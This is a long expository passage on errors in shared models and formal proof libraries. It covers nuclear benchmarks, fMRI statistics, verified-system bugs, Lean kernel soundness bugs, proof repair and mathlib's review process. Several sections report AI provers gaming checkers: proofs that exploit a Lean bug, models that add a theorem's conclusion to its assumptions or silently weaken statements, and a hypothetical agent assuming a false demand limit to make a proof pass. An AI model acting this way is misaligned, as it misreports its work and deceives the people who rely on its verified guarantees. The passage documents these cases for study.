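Nuclear data libraries need relatively few entries, because every plutonium-239 nucleus is the same wherever it is. The main neutron section of ENDF/B-VIII.1 has 558 entries. More are needed where a nucleus's surroundings affect its behavior. For example, slow neutrons scatter differently from uranium metal than from uranium dioxide, and the section that covers such effects grew from 33 entries to 114 in this release. CSEWG had to change the format because the section had outgrown its range of code numbers. In biology nearly everything depends on its surroundings, which is why Kemmer's team had to recalibrate their liver model for human cells.

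The experiments are also unusually informative. An assembly is either critical or measurably close to it, and the uncertainty in k can be as low as 0.001. Drug researchers can run hundreds of laboratory tests, as they did for Mohr's heart-fibre model, but living tissue varies far more than a critical assembly. Nobody can repeat an epidemic with one factor changed. People may also behave differently after hearing about a study or a new rule, so the measured rate of compliance with one lockdown may not hold for the next.

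Regulators require a company that wants a licence for a fuel store to compare its calculations with experiments, which gives companies and governments a reason to pay for benchmarks and report problems. Medical regulators judge models product by product, and biologists have no shared set of benchmarks, like the ICSBEP handbook, that every organ model must be tested against. Models of voters or crowds are usually not regulated.

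Finally, nuclear engineers can use a large safety margin. If a store's calculated k is too high, they can move the containers further apart or add material that absorbs neutrons, at a modest cost. Doctors can't always leave a large margin, because too little of a drug may harm the patient as well as too much. Power grid operators have a similar problem, since they have to keep supply close to demand.

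Pumps, valves and structural steel come closer to meeting these conditions. Manufacturers make many nearly identical copies, can test them to failure on rigs, and can often oversize them cheaply, although pumps, unlike plutonium nuclei, wear out.

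## How an error in a shared component spreads

Suppose five water companies each need a model of household demand, and any such model has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. If each company builds its own and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one company has a bad model is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

and the chance that all five do is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If they share one model, both chances are 1%.

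The expected number of companies with a bad model is 0.05 with or without sharing. Sharing makes an error rarer but lets it reach all five companies at once, which is worse if five failures together do more than five times the harm of one. That might be true for water companies, because a town whose tank is empty can often get water from a neighbouring town, but not if the neighbour's tank is empty too.

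Sharing also lets the companies pool their checking. If pooling cut the chance of an error to 0.2%, the expected number of companies with a bad model would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. But the chance that all five have a bad model would still be 20 million times higher than with separate models.

### A wrong limit on water demand

Suppose the library's demand component gives a maximum draw of 8 m³ an hour because its makers measured demand in a cool summer, but the true maximum is 12. The component guarantees a draw between 4 and 8, and the tank's contract assumes the same range, so the contracts are compatible and every proof still passes the checker.

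On a hot day, the draw rises to 12 m³ an hour and stays there. The tank can fall from 20 m³ to 14 m³ while the operator reacts. With the pump running, it then loses 2 m³ an hour and empties in seven hours.

A company whose pump delivers 15 m³ an hour would not be harmed, because its tank would still gain 3 m³ an hour. So the number of companies that import the component is an upper limit on the number in danger. But neighbouring towns tend to have hot weather at the same time, so companies with smaller pumps could run out of water on the same day.

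### False positives in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in many thousands of small blocks of the brain. With so many comparisons, some blocks will seem active by chance. To deal with this, researchers often keep only the blocks above a cutoff, then test whether neighbouring blocks form a larger cluster than noise would produce. Most rely on a few shared packages for this calculation, and *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* names SPM, AFNI and FSL among the popular ones.

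In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested these three packages by analysing scans of people at rest as if they had been doing a task, so any response to the task was a false positive. About 5% of analyses should have produced one, but with some settings up to 70% did. The main cause was an unrealistic assumption, shared by all three packages, about how noise in neighbouring blocks is related. Agreement between the packages would therefore have been weak evidence that a cluster was real.

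The 2016 paper first said that its results called some 40,000 studies into question. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson later withdrew that number, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 studies had used the riskiest kind of setting. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that the method fails only when researchers choose a low cutoff, and that this was already well known. *Cluster failure* (Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues, 2017) points out that the error rate also depends heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, which the 2016 paper had not discussed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) responds to critics and explores the limitations of the 2016 paper.

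It was hard to establish which studies the error had affected, because that depended on the settings each team had chosen and nobody kept a register of them. Some studies escaped the error only because they were less careful and made no formal correction for multiple comparisons. The survey of thresholds cites an earlier review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, in which 41% reported no such correction.

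### Errors at the edges of verified software

A formal proof would have forced the packages' authors to state their assumption about noise, but would not have made the assumption true. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for errors of this kind. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

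They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, or in what that code relied on. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found no errors in the protocols that coordinate the computers, although mature unverified systems have many such errors. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented errors in the parts they covered.

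Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. Verdi's server relied on each client request arriving in one piece, and it crashed when only part of one came. Chapar's servers depended on a reliable network, so a duplicated message could make an old value overwrite a newer one.

One of Chapar's faults came from a standard library for OCaml, the programming language Chapar runs in. If a message was too large to send, a library function kept part of it in memory and could attach that part to a later message. Fonseca and colleagues also reported the problem to OCaml's developers, because the function is hard to use correctly and its documentation doesn't mention this behavior. Other verified systems that use the library may have the same fault.

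The specification bugs did no immediate harm, but they weakened the guarantee. IronFleet's program detects duplicate requests so that it carries out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and didn't consider the property part of their specification. A user who assumed that the specification guaranteed it could still build a faulty application on a correctly verified component.

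kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* reports more than 105 million automated test runs of a verified compression program written in Lean. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. The fault affected every version of Lean up to then.

### Wrong definitions in formal mathematics

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of mathematical problems used to test AI provers. Its programs checked about 10,000 formal statements and reported 4,833 possible faults, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. Both counts include duplicates, because several collections are copies or subsets of others. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in one of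 the five collections.

One faulty statement had conditions that nothing could satisfy, as did the tank's first Lean definition on a day when the pump starts at noon. Others were wrong because of Lean's conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, 5 − 8 is 0. If an author recorded the tank's volume as a natural number, households could draw 8 m³ from a tank that contains only 5 m³, and the 3 m³ shortfall would disappear without an error message. Every model that imported that tank would have the same fault.

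Sometimes the source is wrong before anyone formalises it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems in Lean, lists statements that changed in the literature as people repeated them, usually because of typos. Errors can therefore spread by copying even without a shared library.

A wrong benchmark statement affects the score of every prover that attempts it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects can push scores up or down. But the 40% figure is probably weak evidence about mathlib, because people rarely build on a benchmark statement once they have proved it, whereas mathlib's contributors use its definitions constantly and have more chances to notice a fault.

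Even careful work on a single theorem can contain errors of this kind. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes two problems in the statements that its formal proof took from the literature. The team had formalised one published claim correctly, but the claim was false. Another formal statement didn't match its source.

### Faults in proof checkers

A fault in a proof checker can in principle affect every theorem that relies on it. A June presentation by Lean (2026) reports more than 250,000 installations of Lean and more than 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on it.

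In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to extracts from the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel had skipped a check on part of certain definitions. An independently written checker, nanoda, made that check, but a week-old version of it accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its code for such definitions was ported from the kernel's.

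The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Lean's ordinary front end catches the faulty definition, so triggering the bug required sending the definition directly to the kernel, which few people would do by accident. Lean's release notes describe another kernel bug, fixed six days earlier, that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a fault outside the kernel, in Lean's handling of text, that let a meaningless proof appear to pass.

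Bugs like these seem to have done little damage in the past. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, told Schmalz (2012) that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a prover's soundness bugs, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. AI provers could change that because they produce many more proofs, and training rewards them when the checker accepts a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three supposed proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on an earlier Lean bug. A fault that people would hardly ever trigger by accident could matter in a library written by many AI agents.

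### Do separate programs fail separately?

The usual remedy is to have several teams build the same thing and compare the results. The one-in-ten-billion figure at the start of this section rests on the assumption that separate models go wrong independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same assumption for programs in 1984 and published a full account in 1986.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

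Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they described to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification.

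Comparing two separate programs would still have exposed roughly 98% of failures. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in the million cases, while a pair failed together about 13 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together less than once.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper had already answered some likely objections. Most of the programmers had little work experience, but one of the most experienced wrote a program that shared several faults with others. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, but companies would probably duplicate only small, critical parts of a system anyway. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not hold for other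 problems. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, adds that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

In the example of five water companies, suppose that half of each company's 1% error risk came from a textbook that all five used. The chance that all five had a bad model would then be about 0.5%. That is 50 million times the one-in-ten-billion chance if their errors were independent, and half the 1% chance if they all shared a single model.

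Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with this again. Versions from the same language model may share mistakes, much as related climate models do.

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways parts could fail together and changing the design to remove them. A second set of readings from the same cool summer would do little to check the demand limit, but an engineer could calculate how much water the town's pipes can carry. If the answer were 12 m³ an hour, the library's figure of 8 would need an explanation.

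### Recalling a faulty component

A formal library can automate much of a recall. When the maintainers change the limit from 8 to 12 and a company imports the new version, the proof checker rejects the company's existing proof that its tank never runs dry. The library's import records also show which projects to warn, information that brain-imaging researchers had no way to get.

Correcting a shared component doesn't help a company that never updates or that works from its own copy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least five widely used versions of one benchmark, some with undocumented corrections, and researchers often didn't say in their papers which version they had used. A correction can also make results worse for users whose other errors had compensated for the mistake, as happened with plutonium data.

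AI controllers are harder to recall. Wang and colleagues note that a controller trained inside a simulated world may no longer use the model once deployed, but can keep the biases it learned there. A pump controller trained on demand of up to 8 m³ an hour would have to be retrained after the correction, so the library would also need to record which controllers were trained on each component.

Library authors can limit how far an error spreads by leaving the measured maximum draw out of the shared theorem. The tank's proof works for any maximum draw up to 10 m³ an hour, the rate at which the pump delivers. If the theorem states this as a condition, each company has to supply a maximum draw from its own meters. All of them can still use the same proof, but a bad measurement affects only the company that made it.

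### Testing definitions and watching the real system

Testing definitions is another defence, and many physics projects already require it. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) describes how mathlib's contributors also test candidate definitions on standard theorems, although mainly to see whether the definitions are convenient to use.

Fonseca and colleagues developed a complementary method, negative testing, in which a tool disables parts of a program and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be incomplete. For the tank, a modeller could raise the draw to 12 and confirm that the safety proof fails. If the proof still succeeded, the specification or the model would not account for demand.

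None of these tests would reveal that the figure of 8 was wrong, because the error is in the measurement behind it and the definition is sound. A flow meter on the tank's outlet would reveal the error. Once the draw rose above 8, the company would have at least seven and a half hours before the tank ran dry, even if the rise came at the worst moment and the operator was slow to start the pump. That might be long enough to ask households to use less.

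Sharing a model can also reveal an error sooner. If demand in each town exceeds 8 m³ an hour about once in five years, a company with its own model might wait five years for the first warning. Five companies that share a model would together see one about every year, if the hot days didn't all coincide. But the other four would benefit only if the company that saw the warning reported its reading and somebody passed it on.

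## Updating shared definitions without breaking proofs

When one of the five companies reports a draw above 8 m³ an hour, the library's maintainers have to change a component that other people's proofs already use. This is harder than updating ordinary code, because a proof can depend on how a definition is written and can break even if a rewrite changes no result. A program usually keeps running after somebody rewrites a function it calls, as long as the function's inputs and results stay the same.

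*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example from Rocq. Rocq's standard definition of a list has two cases, the empty list and an element in front of another list. Swapping the two cases doesn't change what a list is, but it breaks a short library proof about reversing lists, because the proof deals with the empty list first. The problem grows with the size of the proof. The seL4 operating system kernel has more than a million lines of proof, and Ringer and colleagues note that even experts sometimes give up when a verified program changes.

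In return, the checker finds every proof that a change breaks, whereas a changed program may start giving wrong answers without an error message.

### Three kinds of change

| Change | Example in the tank library | What the library claims about real tanks | What a broken proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | "draw" becomes "demand" | The same | The new name |
| Restructuring a definition | The volume is in litres instead of m³ | The same | A translation of the old proof |
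| Revising an empirical fact | The maximum draw rises from 8 to 12 m³ an hour | Something different | A new proof, if one exists |

After a change of the first two kinds, the old theorem is still true, but maintainers have to restate it and prove it in the new terms. A revised measurement may make the theorem false.

Corrected definitions fall in between. The first Lean definition of a tank history allowed no history for a day when the pump started at noon. The corrected definition allows such days, so theorems proved about the old one may fail for it, even though nobody has made a new measurement. A library should treat such a correction like a revised fact.

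### How mathlib copes

Mathlib changes constantly, and *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains how its maintainers limit the breakage. According to the paper, most adjustments users have to make are simple, such as replacing an old name. When contributors rename a theorem or definition, they leave a deprecation marker that connects the old name to the new one. For several months, anyone who uses the old name gets a warning with the replacement, but their proof still works.

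Renamed files need a different method, because Lean looks for a project's imported files before it can show any warnings. If the old file were gone, any project that imports it would stop building. Contributors therefore leave a stand-in file under the old name, with a warning that lists the suggested replacements.

Other tools discourage proofs that break easily. Lean's `simp` command simplifies a statement using thousands of lemmas that contributors have marked for it. Suppose a proof about the tank uses `simp` and then rewrites the exact expression `V - d`. If somebody later marks a lemma that simplifies this expression further, the rewriting step fails even though the proof hasn't changed. One of mathlib's linters (programs that flag suspicious code) warns when a step that needs an exact expression follows a step like `simp`, whose result can change.

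Another linter checks for sections that have no end marker. Contributors can easily lose the marker when they move code between files, and the section's assumptions may then apply to later theorems and change what they mean. In a library of world models, that could add an unintended condition to a safety claim.

Such effects are hard for a reviewer to see because they can appear far from their cause. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) describes an earlier linter whose first version found more than a hundred simplification lemmas that Lean could never apply. Some had worked in their own files until lemmas in later files interfered with them.

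Contributors who change mathlib have to deal with the effects throughout the library, but projects outside it do their own updating. These projects receive the warnings and can use the same linters. Baanen and colleagues report that updates still require manual work, though prototype tools can replace deprecated names automatically. Lean had no tool for testing a change on the projects that depend on it, although its developers were planning one. A project that falls too far behind may no longer be able to contribute its results to mathlib.

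### Archives that update their entries

Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs keeps its entries working with each new release of Isabelle, which is work that mathlib leaves to others. Authors can therefore move on while their proofs remain usable. However, a change to Isabelle's basic libraries may break many other people's proofs, and somebody has to repair them before the next release. Baanen and colleagues put the archive at 4.8 million lines, compared with 1.9 million for mathlib, and mention tools that test how a change affects dependent projects. The archive enforces its linter only on new entries, so the maintainers do not have to rewrite the old ones.

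Lean Pool is a newer collection organized the same way, in which AI agents do most of the upkeep. Ilin (2026) reports in *Lean Pool* that it holds 211 projects with 3.2 million lines. Each time Lean and mathlib move to a new version, agents rebuild the collection and repair what fails. One upgrade broke 100 of 143 projects, and another broke 3 of 148. After the most recent upgrade, the collection needed more work beyond the agents' first repairs before everything built again. Apart from one page, AI wrote nearly all of Ilin's paper, though he takes responsibility for it.

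The Palomar Registry, which Ilin uses for comparison, keeps each verified version unchanged, and authors submit a new version if they want to update it. This takes the registry little work, but two entries that rely on different versions of mathlib may not work together. An archive of world models maintained like Isabelle's would keep the proofs working, but it would not check whether the pump data are still right, since someone has to measure that with a flow meter.

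### Carrying proofs across equivalent types

Proof repair means updating a proof automatically after a definition changes. Ringer and colleagues built Pumpkin Pi for the second kind of change, in which a type (a kind of mathematical object, such as lists or whole numbers) gets a new but equivalent definition. Two types are equivalent if functions can convert each into the other and back without losing information. The tool works in three steps.

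1. The user describes how the parts of the old type correspond to parts of the new one. For four common classes of change, the tool finds the correspondence itself.
2. Rocq translates every proof script into a detailed internal form called a proof term. The tool goes through this term and replaces each old part with its new counterpart.
3. It turns the new term back into a script that a person can read, although the user may have to tidy it.

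Rocq checks the new proof in the usual way, so a fault in the tool can't produce a false theorem.

Unary and binary numbers are the classic test. In unary, a number is either zero or the successor of another number, so 6 is written by applying successor to zero six times. In binary, 6 is 110, which Rocq builds by starting from 1, doubling and adding one to get 3, then doubling to get 6.

The unary proof of n + 0 = n is by induction. The base case is 0 + 0 = 0. The inductive step assumes that n + 0 = n. The definition of unary addition turns (n + 1) + 0 into (n + 0) + 1 by calculation alone, and this equals n + 1 by the assumption.

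The definition of binary numbers has no successor operation, so the user supplies a function that adds one and an induction rule that goes from n to n + 1. Rocq's standard library contains both. But with this rule, the step from (n + 1) + 0 to (n + 0) + 1 no longer follows from calculation. The repaired proof has to cite a lemma wherever the old one relied on that calculation.

Once Ringer and colleagues had set this up, the tool converted addition automatically, but they had to mark by hand the places in the proofs that needed the lemma. The converted addition was slow, so they also showed that the theorems hold for the standard library's fast version of addition. The whole process took about as long as experts had taken to repair such proofs by hand. Pumpkin Pi did save time when the team converted lists into lists that record their own length, which took a few hours instead of days of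 struggling by hand. It saved no time when they added a new case to a type.

Viola, Fan and Ringer (2023), in *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences*, extended the method to types in which different expressions can count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. Isabelle's widely used Transfer package also moves theorems between types, but Ringer and colleagues consider it unsuitable for repair because its results still refer to the old type, so the library could never delete that type.

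In the tank library, a change from cubic metres to litres is an equivalence, so a tool of this kind could turn "the volume stays above 16" into "the volume stays above 16,000". It could not do the same for a change to the maximum draw. A draw of 12 m³ an hour has no counterpart in the old range of 4 to 8, so no conversion can leave every draw unchanged.

Other tools search for new proofs instead of translating old ones. *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (2024) describes super_sketch, an Isabelle tool that splits a goal into smaller ones, runs Isabelle's automatic prover on all of them at once and writes the results into one script. *Apply2Isar* (2026) presents a program that rewrites Isabelle proofs made of bare commands into a structured form. Its developers tried it on 4,461 proofs from the archive. Structured proofs state their intermediate claims, so a maintainer can more easily see which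 step has stopped working.

### Repair by language models

Many proof repairs are small. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) reports 142 proofs that broke for structural reasons after refactoring. A fixed edit that changes a single name repaired 109 of the 139 proofs to which it could apply. But the edit was designed for this kind of failure, so the figure doesn't measure proof repair in general.

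Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on harder cases, twelve failed Isabelle proofs from four of their own projects. They tried five ways of using the language model on each proof, running each three times. A repair counted as valid only if Isabelle accepted it and a separate program confirmed that the language model had changed only the proof.

| Workflow | Valid repairs, out of 36 | Accepted by Isabelle after a forbidden change |
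|---|---|---|
| One attempt, without the error message | 22 | 0 |
| One attempt, with the error message | 24 | 0 |
| Up to four attempts, with the error message from the start | 31 | 3 |
| Up to four attempts, with error messages only after the first | 32 | 3 |
| Up to four attempts, editing only the proof itself | 29 | 0 |

In one of the six forbidden changes, the language model added the theorem's conclusion to its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. Isabelle correctly accepted the result, but it was no longer the theorem the developer had asked for. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports the same problem in Rocq, where a language model silently weakened statements to make them easier to prove.

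The researchers created six of the benchmark's twelve broken proofs by deleting proofs from working files, and all three workflows that allowed several attempts repaired these every time. On the other six, which had failed during real development, each of these workflows succeeded in only 11 to 14 of 18 runs.

Agents can now handle some large updates with little human help. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) includes logs of two sessions in which an agent moved a proof about an Ethereum program from one version of the code to another. The sessions took about 100 and 44 minutes, and each needed one instruction from a person.

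Long proofs have been harder. *RAIN* (2026) cites an AI prover for seL4 that proved about 77% of theorems but only around 20% of the 393 whose known proofs were longer than ten lines. *RAIN*'s system gives the language model Rocq's internal state as well as its error messages, and lets the model rewrite the whole proof.

The evidence on how well AI-written proofs survive later changes is mixed. In the study of reorganised programs, proofs of 10 to 30 lines by AI provers survived 43% of the changes, while the reference proofs survived 11%. But *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a larger AI-assisted project, found that the agent focused on getting the next proof to compile and made poor long-term decisions. Some of its proofs relied on details of definitions, so a change in mathlib could easily break them. The difference may come from scale, because a short proof has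 fewer chances to depend on such details.

Researchers have built several test sets for this work. *APE-Bench* (2025) extracts tasks from mathlib's change history. For Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs, *VerusWeave* (2026) lists sets of 849 repair tasks from real systems code and 150 from small algorithms, and adds 75 on concurrent programs. But every *CAPRI* task had a known repair, and *APE-Bench* checks that its tasks are solvable, so neither set shows what a language model would do if a revised measurement left no valid repair.

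The nearest case is a repair described in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026). CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. Its proof relied on an assumption that became false once programs could modify data already in memory. With help from OpenAI's Codex, the team replaced the assumption and kept the final theorem.

If the maximum draw in the tank library rose to 9 m³ an hour, a similar repair would work. The volume could fall to 15.5 m³, so the theorem that it stays between 16 and 93 m³ would be false, but the tank would still never run dry. At 12 m³ an hour no valid repair exists, and the proof that the tank never runs dry should fail. An agent with permission to edit the whole file might make that proof pass by assuming that the draw never exceeds 8 m³ an hour. When facts are revised, a library should therefore let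 agents edit proofs but not statements, as in the last row of the table.

### Versions and withdrawn guarantees

A library of world models would have to record which version of each component each guarantee depends on. Lean projects already fix the exact versions of the libraries they import, which is called pinning. Nuclear analysts similarly tie a safety limit to one program and one version of the data.

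Pinning keeps other people's changes from breaking a proof, but it also keeps out their corrections. A company that pinned the demand component before the correction could rebuild its project for years, and the checker would accept the proof every time.

The library's import records would show which guarantees used the old component. Such records can be very detailed. Ilin's site for Lean Pool maps about 1.4 million links between 173,000 definitions and theorems. But the records would also have to cover numbers that enter from outside the proofs. For example, a theorem might hold for any maximum draw up to 10, and a company might keep its own figure of 8 in a settings file. If a new measurement gives 12, the theorem no longer covers the company's case, but every proof still checks.

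With these records, maintainers could follow a fixed rule whenever they revise a parameter:

1. Find every guarantee that used the old value.
2. Check whether the new claim implies the old one. If the maximum draw falls from 8 to 7, everything proved for draws up to 8 still holds, and the guarantees stand.
3. Otherwise, suspend the guarantees at once and tell their owners. An owner whose own meters support the old value can have the guarantee restored on that evidence.
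4. Rerun each proof with the new value. A company with a 15 m³ pump would get a new guarantee at a maximum draw of 12, because its tank would stay between 14 and 95.5 m³. A company with a 10 m³ pump would lose its guarantee until it changed something, for example by fitting a valve that limits the draw.

Mathlib's grace period would be unsuitable here because people would spend several months relying on an old demand limit that the maintainers know is wrong. It works for renaming because the old name is as good as the new one. The maintainers could keep the old version available for people who need to reproduce past calculations, as BioModels does, and clearly label it as no longer supporting any guarantee.

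If the library rejected every change that breaks an existing theorem, as ARIA's proof-aware storage could be set up to do, it would reject the correction from 8 to 12. A library therefore has to let a correct measurement invalidate a theorem about a particular tank.

Suspending guarantees also causes problems. A company that loses its proof still has to supply water that day, so it needs a fallback, such as keeping the tank fuller. And if small revisions suspended hundreds of guarantees every month, people would ignore the notices. The second step should prevent many of these suspensions, but only when the revision is in the safe direction.

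### Semantic version numbers

Many software projects use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The first number goes up when an update may break users' code, the second when it adds something without breaking anything, and the third when it only fixes bugs. Package managers, which install libraries, can be set to apply the last two kinds of update automatically and let the user decide on the first.

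The convention suits renaming fairly well. The version becomes 2.5.0 if the old name keeps working during a grace period, and 3.0.0 when the old name is removed. But the convention handles the corrected draw badly. The component keeps its name and form, and only a wrong number has changed, so the correction looks like a bug fix. If it were released as version 2.4.2, projects would get it automatically, and it would break proofs in projects whose maintainers expected a harmless update. If it were released as version 3.0.0, each company would have to choose to install it, and some could keep using the old version without knowing that their guarantees were false.

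Neither label works because these companies need to know whether it is safe to keep the old version, and a version number only shows whether it is safe to update. Security advisories are a better model because they list the versions of a package that have a known weakness and go to people who haven't updated.

Version numbers are also a rough guide to what will break. Lean doesn't promise to follow the convention. In Lean Pool, moving from a release candidate of Lean 4.33 to the first candidate for 4.34 broke 3 of 148 projects. The seemingly smaller step from that candidate to the finished version broke 97 of 191. These upgrades also changed the version of mathlib, which may explain much of the difference.

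In a model library, the effect of a change also depends on the user. Suppose the pump's manufacturer lowers its guaranteed flow from 9.5 m³ an hour to 9. The tank's contract needs only 8, so its proof still holds, but the proof for a town that draws 9.2 would fail. A single version number can't express both results, but a proof checker can check each project against the new contract.

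## Who reviews, maintains and pays for shared libraries

A proof checker can test every project against a revised contract, but someone has to decide whether to change the contract and deal with users whose proofs then fail. Mathlib is the best-documented example of a large community doing this work, although its reviewers have an easier job than reviewers of a model library would.

### How a contribution reaches mathlib

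Users of Lean started mathlib in 2017. It had 140,000 lines of code in 2020, according to seminar slides by Michael Rothgang of the University of Bonn, and about 2.3 million by mid-2026. Many contributors are volunteers or work on it as a side project, and most maintainers also have teaching, supervision or administrative duties.

In 2022 mathlib had 25 maintainers, who handled everything from moderating the chat site to reviewing proofs and discussing funding. Appointing a maintainer was a weighty decision because each one took on all of these duties. In *mathlib organization*, Commelin (2022) announced a plan to divide the work. An admin team of five to eight people, elected every year, would decide procedure and settle disagreements. Maintainers would serve renewable two-year terms and keep the final say over what enters the library. A group of reviewers would recommend contributions to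 the maintainers, and nine people accepted the first invitations in the month of the announcement. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 28 maintainers and 49 reviewers.

A contribution starts as a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the library. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* and the paper by Baanen and colleagues describe the route it takes:

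1. The contributor discusses the idea on the chat site and opens a pull request, preferably a small one.
2. Automated tests compile the code and check that it contains no unproved steps or extra axioms. Scripts label the request by subject and list side effects that a reviewer might miss, such as renamed theorems.
3. Anyone may review it. A reviewer who wants changes adds a label that takes the request off the review queue until the contributor has answered.
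4. When a member of the reviewer group is satisfied, a short command notifies the maintainers. About a third of merged requests have had such a recommendation first.
5. A maintainer gives final approval, or trusts the contributor to make the last corrections and merge the request.
6. A program called bors tests the change together with the current library and merges it only if everything still compiles.

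Mathlib has required review from the beginning, even though the kernel already checks the proofs. Reviewers judge whether a definition is general enough, whether it fits the definitions around it and whether somebody will be able to maintain it. The community's guide therefore doesn't allow the "easy" label, which marks pull requests that a maintainer can approve immediately, on any request that adds or changes a definition, however short. Review also teaches newcomers how to design a library.

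### The review queue

Mathlib's dashboard showed 1,065 open pull requests on 16 September 2024 (Mathlib, 2024). Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 in 2025, and the community's guide gives just under 2,000 for September 2025. The number of maintainers had risen only to about 30.

Fewer than half of the open requests are waiting for a reviewer. Some of the others are drafts, some conflict with later changes, and many are waiting for their authors. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, a plan for the year from October 2025, counted about 300 requests in the review backlog, with a median wait of around two weeks, but still called the queue the main constraint on mathlib's growth.

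GitHub, the website that hosts mathlib, shows only when a request to change the library was last updated, so a bystander's comment makes a neglected request look active. Commelin and Rothgang therefore built a dashboard that adds up the total time each request has spent waiting for review. A triage team also tracks the requests, and a program suggests a reviewer for each one from a file of reviewers' interests.

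The Mathlib Initiative planned to hire a professional editorial team of research mathematicians. It aimed for a response within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. The Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* (2026), a snapshot from 13 May, lists some pull requests that had waited much longer than a week. One that defines sets of tiles had been in the queue for 100 days without a change of status. Another had been in review for 32 days. It contained the mean and variance of the exponential distribution, which engineers often use to model the time until a machine fails. These examples come from the slow end of the list, so they don't show whether the Initiative met its target.

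Mathlib's maintainers also restrict which topics they accept. Under the guide, contributors should ask whether a topic falls within the maintainers' own mathematical interests, because otherwise the maintainers may be unable to keep the code working as Lean changes. Contributors in other areas can publish a separate library that depends on mathlib.

Libraries can also need large amounts of unplanned maintenance. Version 4 of Lean was in effect a new language, and the community spent ten months converting about a million lines to it. The conversion left more than 5,000 notes marking places where a faithful translation had not been possible. Three people dealt with over two-thirds of them in early 2025, and about 1,500 remained.

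### Contributions written by AI

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI but asks them to say which tools they used and how. They must also understand and be able to vouch for everything they submit. According to the project's guide, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls far short of mathlib's standards, and a contribution from someone who doesn't want to learn Lean takes maintainers more effort than it is worth.

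In February 2026 Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Fermat project, asked on the community's chat site what would go wrong if AI agents wrote and maintained a lower-quality copy of mathlib. He expected its proofs to be ten times longer than an expert's but thought such a library might reach useful theorems much sooner (Buzzard, 2026, *sloplib*). Other members raised the computing resources needed to compile it, and the risk that people would stop contributing to mathlib once a poor version of a result existed elsewhere. They disagreed most about definitions. Buzzard thought people could check the important ones without spending much time. Chris Henson, who mostly works on computer science, said he spends significant effort on any definition that AI helped to write.

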